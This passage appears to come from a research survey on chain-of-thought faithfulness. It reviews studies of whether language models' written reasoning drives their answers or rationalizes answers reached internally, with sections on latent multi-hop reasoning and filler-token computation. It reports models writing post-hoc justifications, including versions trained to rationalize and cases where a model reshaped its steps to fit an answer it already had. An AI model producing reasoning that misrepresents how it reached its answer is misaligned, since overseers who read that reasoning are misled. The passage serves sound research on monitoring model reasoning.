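Suppose a researcher disables *A* by fixing it at 0. *B* still copies the input, so *Y* still equals *X*. Disabling *B* alone changes nothing either. Someone who tested only one component at a time might conclude that neither matters, but disabling both leaves *Y* at 0. *Y* is overdetermined, and no experiment that disables a single component can detect this.

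Setting a component to a different value can show whether the output depends on it. When *X* is 0, setting component *A* to 1 changes the output *Y* to 1, so *Y* responds to *A*. The same is true of *B*. The paper shows that if researchers only check which components are enough to reproduce the output, three explanations fit perfectly: *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable. Setting each component to chosen values leaves only the explanation that includes both.

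If *A* is the written reasoning and *B* is the model's internal route, deleting the reasoning is like disabling *A*, and replacing it with different reasoning is like setting *A* to a new value. This is how the models Cox and colleagues tested could keep their answers when dots replaced the reasoning, but often change them when misleading reasoning replaced it.

Altering the text can still fail to reveal its influence on the answer. When *X* is 1, setting *A* to 0 changes nothing because *B* still supplies the 1. Similarly, a model might keep its answer despite a mistake planted in the text because its internal result outweighs the text, even if the original text contributed to that answer.

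Overdetermination differs from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if the first had failed. For example, a hospital may run on the public grid and have a generator that starts when the grid fails. Cutting the grid power leaves the lights on, even though the grid alone had been powering them. Similarly, a language model's text might produce the answer while the internal route is the backup. Deleting the text would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the text had been its only active cause. The roles could also be reversed, with the internal route producing the answer and the text contributing nothing. Only in that case would the researcher be right to conclude from the unchanged answer that the model had not used its reasoning.

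Tests that delete single steps seem to run into this problem. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a common score that removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ |*P*(answer given all steps) − *P*(answer given all steps except step *i*)|

The sum runs over all *T* steps, and a high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. The researchers compared the scores with human labels for 633 FaithCoT-Bench traces from two small open models. In random pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the faithful one scored higher only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

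Faithful traces with right answers had the lowest average score, 0.23, while traces with right answers that annotators had labeled post-hoc averaged 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. If so, redundancy lowers the score even when the reasoning is faithful. The labels are human judgments and don't directly measure the model's internal process, but the same reversal appeared in a separate set of traces where the researchers knew that a hint had changed the answer.

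The score did no better than chance on traces with wrong answers, which contained 69% of the unfaithful reasoning in the full set of labeled traces. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that judged the written text without seeing the correct answer, did better. On the full set, it ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time when the answers were right and 68% when they were wrong.

### Strong and weak beliefs

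*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines when the answer stays the same without the reasoning. The researchers had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer directly and recorded the probability of each option. They called a belief strong if most of the probability fell on one option and weak if it was spread out, and they measured the spread using entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

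They then let each model write out its reasoning and answer again. Four other language models read the reasoning and voted on which option it supported. The researchers counted the model as faithful to its reasoning if its final answer matched that vote. Unfaithfulness in this sense occurred mostly where beliefs were weak, while unchanged answers occurred mostly where beliefs were strong.

But this sense of unfaithfulness leaves out most rationalization. A model that had settled on gold and invented a birth date to support it would count as faithful, because its answer would match its reasoning. The study's closer analysis of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions gives some reason to suspect that strong beliefs shape the text. When the model started with a strong belief, it wrote less, focused on the option that its reasoning ended up supporting, and gave fewer reasons against the others. A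 confident student who was right might write the same way, so these features do not distinguish rationalized reasoning from redundant reasoning.

The researchers also gave one model reasoning that another had written. They chose cases where the reasoning contained enough information to support an answer but contradicted the second model's own first choice. On commonsense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning 50% of the time when its own belief was strong and 78% when it was weak. Mistral-7B followed OLMo2-7B's reasoning 51% and 83% of the time, respectively. The text therefore had considerable influence even when the model's belief was strong. Deleting the text could not have shown this on questions where a model's own reasoning agreed with its belief.

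Training also affects how often reasoning changes an answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of model, mainly on questions where earlier work had found little benefit from written reasoning. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their first answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The models trained with reinforcement learning made more successful corrections than the chat models, which is consistent with reasoning that mostly confirms good first answers and sometimes corrects bad ones.

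Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. They warn that a nearly constant probability does not prove rationalization. In one experiment, they added a misleading cue to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The reasoning model QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged that the cue had decided its answer, even though the probability of that answer was high from the start and barely changed. In some of the imitation-trained models, the probability of the suggested answer often rose during the reasoning, whether or not the text acknowledged the cue. Whether the text acknowledged the cue was therefore not a reliable sign of how much the text influenced the answer.

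### When the test changes the route

Altering the reasoning text avoids some of the problems of deleting it, but a model may notice the alteration and behave differently because of it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which they asked to add two three-digit numbers. The task is easy enough that the model may not need written steps, so it is unclear whether it uses them.

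To add 111 and 435, the model typically splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5. It writes 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. It then writes the sum and a reminder to output only 546. Kang and colleagues made 256 traces with this wording but different numbers, to compare the same step across many problems.

They first changed one number in a step, such as "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked the model's next result. A model that uses the written numbers should continue with 641, and one that ignores them should write 541. Averaged over five steps, the model gave the result implied by the altered number 39.3% of the time. At one step, it just had to copy the final sum from the line before, but it copied the altered number only about half the time.

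This doesn't necessarily mean that most of the steps have no effect on the answer, because the trace contains the number 511 twice, once as the result of the first addition and once at the start of the second. When the researchers changed only the second copy, the next result followed the change in 21.1% of cases, compared with every case when they changed both copies. Similarly, changing only the last written total never affected the final answer, but changing that total and the one before it did so 99.2% of the time.

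The model therefore almost always used the text when the two copies agreed. Changing one copy mainly tested how the model handled a contradiction. Kang and colleagues suggest that in that case it worked out the intermediate sum from the original numbers. They also found that the model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered result, as if both routes were active at once.

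#### What the model wrote next

In a second experiment, the researchers let the model continue freely after the alteration. They sorted 60 continuations by hand and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort all 3,072.

| Continuation | What the model did | By hand | By Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
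| Recovery | Added a step that steered the sum back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, the researchers changed the number the model was about to add to 252 from 100 to 500. The model then subtracted 325, which gave the correct sum, 427. It is hard to see how it could have chosen 325 without already having the answer, or something close to it. An internal result can therefore shape the written steps, as rationalization requires. But the result was correct and the researchers had introduced the mistake, so the example does not show that the model would also adjust its steps to reach a wrong answer.

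Kang and colleagues classify recoveries and overrides as justification, and corrections and follow-throughs as reasoning. They are unsure about corrections, because the model may have detected the error only because it conflicted with an answer the model already had. A redundant derivation could also produce such a conflict, since the model would be comparing two results and correcting the one that was wrong.

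The table also shows a flaw in the mistake test that Lanham and colleagues used. The model uses the text in both corrections and follow-throughs, but corrections end with the original answer and follow-throughs end with a new one. Counting unchanged answers would group the corrections, which made up at least two-thirds of the continuations, with the overrides.

#### Getting past the model's reaction

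Kang and colleagues then looked for signs that the alteration had changed how the model worked. They focused on the second addition, where changing one copy of the number had affected the next result only 21.1% of the time. They used activation patching, which here meant copying the internal state for the altered number into a run with the original text, one layer at a time.

The model tended to use the altered number if the change came in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept its original result if the change came earlier or later. The researchers infer that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the trace. On this account, a change at the start produces a mismatch that the model detects, so it uses other sources instead. A change in the middle layers comes after the comparison but before the model has computed its result, so the model uses the altered number.

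The last experiment tested whether the model avoids using an altered number by changing its attention pattern, meaning how much weight each position in the text gives to each earlier one. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 unaltered addition problems and imposed them on the altered traces, making the model attend to the altered text as it would to unaltered text. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from altered problems, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so holding attention fixed does not by itself explain the increase.

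These results look like preemption. In an ordinary run, the model seems to take the number from its written reasoning, and it uses other routes to the answer only when researchers alter that reasoning. If so, the original figure of 21.1% describes how the model responds to an altered trace and greatly understates how much it uses an intact one.

The evidence has limits. The researchers report the clearest effect for one step of one easy task. Imposing normal attention raised the figure at most other steps, but the model often produced stray numbers at the first addition, and the figure fell at one copying step. Imposing attention can evidently damage the computation as well as reveal it. With different prompts, and with a small DeepSeek model, most steps followed the alteration almost always or almost never.

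Altering the reasoning can also overstate how much the model relied on it. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an internal state that normally has no effect activated a dormant pathway and changed the output. If a planted mistake changes the answer, that is therefore good evidence that the model can use its written reasoning, but weaker evidence that it was using it before the mistake was planted.

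### Tests on models trained to rationalize

One way to check a test is to try it on a model whose reasoning is known to be post-hoc. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* does this with versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. One version trained on 5,000 examples for each of three puzzles, with the right answer already in the prompt, and learned to write out a derivation of an answer it had just read. Other versions learned to put their reasoning in code, or to write about an unrelated problem before answering. For comparison, a healthy version learned from ordinary reasoning.

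The paper proposes three measures, each of which compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the reasoning. Necessity removes the reasoning, paraphrasability rewords it, and substantivity replaces it with reasoning about something else. Necessity has the following formula, where *p* is the probability of the answer with reasoning and *q* the probability without it:

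necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model needs its reasoning, and a score near 0 is supposed to mean that it doesn't. Each measure broadly detected the fault it was designed for. Necessity distinguished the post-hoc version from the healthy one, rewording the reasoning exposed the code, and swapping in irrelevant reasoning exposed the version that worked out its answers internally. Some signals appeared later in training than others, and the rewording signal tended to fade.

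The result for post-hoc reasoning is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the post-hoc version, they left the right answer in its prompt, so the model only had to copy it. The measure did detect that the model had a source for its answer other than the reasoning, but the researchers had supplied that source.

The experiment also could not show whether the necessity measure distinguishes rationalized from redundant reasoning. The researchers chose puzzles that a comparable model solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it, so healthy reasoning was nearly always necessary. On a question like the one about Tesla, a model with sound but redundant reasoning could also score low, and the measure would flag both it and the model that had been given its answer. The other two measures would not resolve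 this, because the paper makes no firm prediction about how post-hoc reasoning should score on them.

The formula can also err in the opposite direction, overstating necessity when the model is very confident. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of the answer from 95% to 5%, necessity is 0.97. If it lowers the probability from 99.9% to 99%, necessity is 0.82, although the model would almost certainly have given the same answer. This happens because necessity depends on the ratio between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which can be large even when both probabilities are close to 1.

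The training set was also limited because it supplied only correct answers. The model never had to choose between defending a wrong answer and correcting it, so its behavior in training is as consistent with honest use of an answer key as with rationalization. This behavior may also be a poor model of rationalization that arises without instruction. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer and trained classifiers on the models' activations, but these classifiers failed to identify the reasoning that human annotators had labeled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on cases where an unmentioned hint had changed the answer did better, but only for some models and question sets.

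## Chaining facts without writing them down

Written reasoning can be redundant only if the model can also work out the answer internally. For the Tesla question, the model would have to find Tesla's age at death and use it to look up an element before writing a word. Until recently, most experiments suggested that models were bad at this and that many of their successes came from something simpler than reasoning.

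### Two-hop questions and their shortcuts

A two-hop question requires the model to combine two facts, and the bridge entity is the thing that connects them. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names. If each fact is a relation *r* that leads from one entity *e* to another, the prompt asks for

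*e*₃ = *r*₂(*r*₁(*e*₁)), where *r*₁(*e*₁) = *e*₂

Here *e*₁ is the song, *e*₂ is Stevie Wonder and *e*₃ is his mother, Lula. In the Tesla question, the bridge is the number 86. A three-hop question has two bridges, and a four-hop question has three.

Models often recall two facts correctly when asked about each separately but fail a question that combines them. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), these failures vary so much between subjects and settings that they cast doubt on whether models combine facts robustly.

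A model can also get a two-hop question right without combining the two facts. It may have memorized the link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, because many web pages mention both. Or it may guess a common answer of the right type, such as a famous singer's famous wife.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to filter such shortcuts out of a set of 82,020 questions. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model completed either one with "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question for that model. This removed 10–14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter can miss questions that a model has memorized in full, because deleting words also changes the text it memorized.

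### Two lookups at different depths

Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops separately in three LLaMA-2 models from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test whether the models found the bridge, they changed the song in the prompt from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the activations at the end of the song's description pointed more strongly towards the name Stevie Wonder. Across 45,595 such prompts, the activations shifted towards the right name in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both figures come from the layer with the highest rate.

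To test whether the models used the bridge, the researchers nudged the activations to strengthen it and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so larger models were no better at using the bridge, although they were better at finding it. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

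The results behind these averages vary widely between types of question. The largest model showed strong evidence of both hops on 12 of the 52 types. The tests also count only the direction of each change, so a tiny movement towards the right answer counts as much as a large one. Yang and colleagues add that the models may use other routes the tests do not detect.

Biran and colleagues tried to locate the two lookups. They copied the vector at the word "Imagine" from one layer and inserted it into a different prompt, which listed short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with a placeholder. If the model then described John Lennon, the copied vector contained the bridge. This method, called Patchscopes, found the bridge in 41 to 78% of cases across six models.

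In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions that the model answered correctly, the bridge first became readable around layer 8, and the answer became readable at the last word of the prompt around layer 17. Between those layers, attention carried information from "Imagine" to the last word, and blocking it often kept the model from producing the answer. The researchers concluded that the model identifies John Lennon in its earlier layers and looks up his wife in later ones.

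This order can cause failures because the model may identify John Lennon only after the layers that store the fact about his wife. The model then has the correct bridge but can't use it, just as it couldn't use Tesla's age if it worked that out too late to look up an element.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts. They recorded a vector at a later layer, then reran the prompt with that vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The rest of the computation ran as usual, so the vector went through some of the same layers a second time. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

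That range reflects the best choice of layers for each question, which the researchers identified only afterwards. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the successes may be luck. The timing of the bridge gives only mixed support. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average for failed questions than for successful ones, and in one of those four the difference was a fifth of a layer.

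### When the answer appears before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models generally resolve the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3, the bridge in two-hop questions first became readable around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10, as expected. But in four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at 5.6.

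In a strict chain of lookups, the first result must come before the last. Liu and colleagues propose instead that the early layers recall many facts related to the question's wording, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects the relevant one. On this account, the orderly sequence in two-hop questions is only the most likely pattern of recall.

The evidence that answers appear early is stronger than the evidence that these early answers matter. When the researchers corrupted early-layer activations at the end of the question, the damage was considerable in GPT-J but much smaller in Llama 3, the stronger model. The average layers also come only from questions the models answered correctly, so a correct guess based on the wording would be included and would look like an answer that appeared before its bridge. In GPT-J, the first bridge still appeared before the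 answer on average for four-hop questions when the researchers read the bridge at the question's subject.

Written reasoning is redundant if the model can reach the answer internally, in whatever order. But if the answer comes from broad recall, the model may not be following internally the steps it would write down.

### Combining invented facts

A model may have memorized the answer to a question about real people, and researchers can't rule this out because they can't search all the text a large model was trained on. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

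The researchers then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on this material. For 450 triplets, the training text included both the single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243 triplets, the training text included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

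The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right city was about as likely as a city picked at random from the other answers.

The experiment also tested whether the order of layers explains the failure. If facts ended up in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers then forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the lower layers on the marriages and the higher layers on the birthplaces, but accuracy without reasoning stayed at chance. A bridge that arrives too late may explain some failures on natural facts, but it can't explain this one.

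Models did better in three other settings:

- **Both facts in the same training document.** Accuracy rose above zero, but training on such documents may link Russ directly to Showing, in which case the model doesn't need to combine anything.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model could find them among ten unrelated triplets and combine them, without having to recall either from memory.
- **One invented fact and one natural fact.** The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the language's creator, whom the model knew from its original training.

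In the last setting, models answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was invented for the experiment, so no training text could have linked her to Scala's creator, and the models must have gone through Scala. This is the clearest evidence that a language model can combine two facts internally, although it often fails. The models recalled about 65% of the natural facts and more than 99% of the invented ones, so combining them more reliably could have roughly tripled their score.

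It is less clear why one natural fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the form of the bridge causes the trouble. A model that learns that Russ's spouse is Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs "Hay" as an input to find Hay's birthplace. The internal vector that works well for one purpose may work poorly for the other. Writing the name down solves the problem because it turns the output into an input. But this hypothesis alone does not explain the success with Scala.

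### What training has to supply

One explanation is that an entity must appear in combined facts during a model's original training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with small models trained from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birthday, an employer, other details, a friend and an enemy. All of them had ordinary biographies in the training text, but only one group also appeared in sentences that combined two facts.

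Without such sentences, a model that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly scored close to zero on two-hop questions. The best mixture of training sentences raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the exposed group whose questions the researchers had kept out of later fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% for people outside that group under all nine training recipes. A version of the model with a more modern design produced similar results.

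Even the 76% may not show composition. Training worked only when it included sentences that gave a fact about someone's friend without naming the friend. These sentences state the combined fact directly, so the model could have memorized it. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near 1% even for the exposed group. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

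Karmim and colleagues also describe exposure as a necessary condition for composition, which seems to conflict with the Scala experiment. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen had never appeared in a combined fact, yet the model could sometimes get from her to the language's creator. The two results are compatible if the bridge, rather than the starting person, needs exposure. Scala appears in many contexts in ordinary text, whereas the unexposed people in the later experiment never served as a bridge. Differences in the models' size and training could also explain the contrast. Karmim and colleagues leave open how their finding applies to natural text.

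The amount of training matters too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said who was born in the same year as whom, and asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining two of these statements. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, although ordinary transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else. Under those simpler conditions, every model was at least 99% accurate when a single statement contained the answer. In the experiment with invented spouses, Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on far more text, could combine facts given in the prompt.

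### Natural facts in large models

In a study published in January 2026, Greenblatt found much better results in the largest commercial models. He joined real facts that nobody would normally mention together, rather than invented ones, because models seem to combine invented facts less easily than facts from their original training. To answer one of his three-hop questions, a model must name the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died.

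Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers so that guessing would rarely work. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time, and he applied the same limit to the intermediate steps. He also excluded phrases such as "17th US president", which texts use so often for Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 97% of the questions correctly, so the questions were clear and the facts well known.

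| Model, without written reasoning | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, gave the model more positions at which to compute. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

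The drop at four hops is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. If Gemini 3 Pro made each connection between facts successfully 60% of the time, it would correctly answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% Greenblatt measured, and about 22% of four-hop questions. The near-chance result at four hops is more consistent with a model that runs out of usable layers, although the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

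Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted replies that contained any as wrong, which may have lowered its scores. If some reasoning had remained hidden, the model should have done better on four-hop questions, which are easy to solve in writing. Allowing longer replies, which would have made hidden reasoning more useful, didn't change the results much.

The scores depend on which facts the questions use. When two-hop questions used better-known facts, the score of Claude Opus 4 with filler rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%. A single percentage therefore does not measure a model's general ability to combine facts.

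### Measurements since January 2026

Open models can now also answer many two-hop questions without writing out the steps. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them in October 2026 with reasoning switched off. It used chains of real facts from the database Wikidata, and only those in which the model knew every fact. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models that it examined most closely correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, but no more than 12% of questions with four or more hops.

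The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains. They correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions, and Kimi correctly answered 58% of five-hop questions. But having the facts in the prompt didn't make every two-step problem easy. In another test, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a direct neighbor of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time.

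In the tests that rely on memory, models may have memorized some of the answers instead of chaining facts. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata links the first entity directly to the last, but ordinary web pages can still mention the two together. One of their examples asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, which many articles about the film could include.

The largest reported improvement came with OpenAI's looped model, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Subramani gave 24 mostly multi-hop questions to Astra and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that neither had used any reasoning tokens. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question described that city less directly than the last.

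| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, but with Einstein's birthplace in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The estimate is based on a small set of questions, with 20 to 50 attempts at each, and Astra may not have needed every step. Surnames tend to have between four and ten letters, so a model could guess the element fairly often, which makes Sol's 30% on the easiest version only weak evidence of reasoning. But guessing can't explain Astra's 70% on the next version, or why its accuracy fell as the description grew longer.

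Looping might help for the same reason back-patching did, by giving the model another chance to look up a fact after it has found the bridge. Subramani finds this explanation plausible but did not test it. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and attributes less of Astra's performance to it. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the question, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

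A broader test gives a similar result. Researchers sometimes summarize a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5 at about 3 minutes without written reasoning and estimated that the figure had been doubling roughly every year. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with much better results on tasks that require serial steps, including chains of lookups. But Subramani points out that Astra still fails multi-hop questions that a person who knows the facts could answer in under two minutes, so long chains of facts seem to be unusually hard to follow without writing.

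### From an ability to a particular trace

The experiments show that a model's correct written two-step derivation can be redundant, because some models can combine two facts internally. Whether it is redundant depends first on the question. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro failed 54% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions. Its written reasoning was probably necessary on those questions, unless the method of suppressing its reasoning caused the failures.

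Whether a model needs written reasoning can also vary from one attempt to the next. Astra answered the question about Ulm correctly 62% of the time without it, so a written derivation would be unnecessary on some attempts and would correct the answer on others. Researchers therefore need to ask each question repeatedly without reasoning, because a single lucky or unlucky reply could put the question in the wrong group.

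Even a model that always answers correctly without writing out its reasoning might have memorized the answer, or might compute it differently when it has room to write. A no-CoT test also can't show whether the model would correct a wrong early answer or defend it when reasoning in writing.

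## Computing over filler tokens

A model that answers immediately has only a few token positions between the question and the answer at which to compute. Written reasoning can add hundreds more. The model runs all its layers at each position, whatever token is there, so written reasoning might help partly by allowing more computation, and not only through its content.

Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, which allow extra computation but have no bearing on the question. The filler might be a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Suppose a model gets the Tesla question wrong when it answers at once, but right when it first writes its sentences about Tesla's life. If it also gets the question right after a row of dots, the extra computation was enough, and the model did not need to write "86". If filler raised accuracy as much as reasoning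 did across a set of questions, the gain would come from extra computation and not from what the text says.

Some researchers also measure faithfulness by replacing the reasoning with dots. Zaman and Srivastava describe a common measure that counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model's answer stays the same after the replacement. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning more faithful, scores models by the share of answers that change. Besides the general problem with unchanged answers, these measures can be skewed by a model's ability to use dots. If dots help a model find the answer, a model that gets better at using them will score as less faithful, even if its written reasoning stays the same. Zaman and Srivastava reduce this risk by replacing the whole text with a single "...", which gives the model few dots to use.

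### Why filler adds width but little depth

At each dot, attention can bring in information from the question, and the model's layers can process it. The hidden states at those positions can therefore carry information about the question even though the dot tokens contain none, and the model can attend to those states when it produces the answer.

Filler tokens don't let the model send a result back to its first layer, as written reasoning does, because the researcher fixes the tokens in advance. A chain of dependent steps still has to fit into a single pass through the layers, so filler adds very little serial depth.

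Filler is therefore best suited to work that a model can do in parallel. To check whether 221 is prime, for example, a model could test 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as divisors at six different positions, all in the same layers. Filler helps less when each step needs the result of the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, worked out what an idealized transformer can do with blank tokens. If the number of layers is fixed and the number of blanks can grow as any power of the question's length, the model can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates can take majority votes. Adding more blanks never takes the model outside this class, but repeating some of its layers does, if standard conjectures hold. It can then solve problems such as determining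 whether two points in a large network are connected.

This ceiling applies to problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't rule out gains on short chains of steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt notes that filler can't remove the limit set by the number of layers but can help with very serial problems. For example, a model might find Tesla's age more reliably by computing it at several positions at once.

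### From no benefit to modest gains

In early experiments, Lanham and colleagues gave models rows of dots of many lengths, up to the length of the longest reasoning sample for each question. Accuracy didn't rise, and on some tests it fell slightly. They concluded that the models were not using the extra tokens for helpful computation.

These results left open whether transformers can't use filler or hadn't learned to. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models (34 million parameters, four layers) on a puzzle called 3SUM. Each question lists short strings of digits, and the model has to say whether any three of them add to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 15, 42 and 53 qualify, because 1 + 4 + 5 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

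A model can spread this work over the dots. At each dot, one layer adds a different pair of strings and the next looks for a third string that completes the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. On inputs of 12 three-digit strings, models reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without them. The 66% was close to guessing, although the models without dots trained for five times as many steps.

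The models learned to use dots from training data in which half the examples had the sums of all the pairs written out in place of the dots. These sums showed a method that the models could carry out in parallel. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. Written examples in which each step depended on earlier ones, as in most ordinary reasoning, didn't teach the models to use dots either. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in their design prevented it.

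By late 2025, some large commercial models did benefit from filler tokens, apparently without special training. Greenblatt gave models 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems and did not let them reason in writing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it answered immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before its answer. Stating the problem five times also gave 51%. The type of filler hardly mattered, since dots gave 50% and 300 words of placeholder Latin gave 51%.

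The prompt also included an explanation that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, which might have improved its answers by itself. When a reader asked about this, Greenblatt ran the test with the explanation but no filler, and accuracy was 45.8%. With filler but no explanation, it was 50.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from the filler tokens.

Repeating the problem could also help because attention only covers the text so far. A model processes the start of a problem before it has any information about the end, but in a second copy, every word comes after the whole problem. Weaker models tended to gain more from repetition than from filler, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 gained about equally from both. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lets models that can use it solve problems that take people about 1.3 times as long as the ones they can solve without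 it.

The gains were larger on generated arithmetic problems, where counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59%, though counting to 1,000 raised it only to 56%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these problems fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% when the problem was repeated. Older models such as GPT-4 showed no measurable gain from either filler or repetition. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt can't rule out that filler helps only with that part.

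### Reading what the model computes at the dots

Accuracy alone can't show what happens at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) investigates this in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models whose activations researchers can inspect. The study uses four kinds of question with clear intermediate values.

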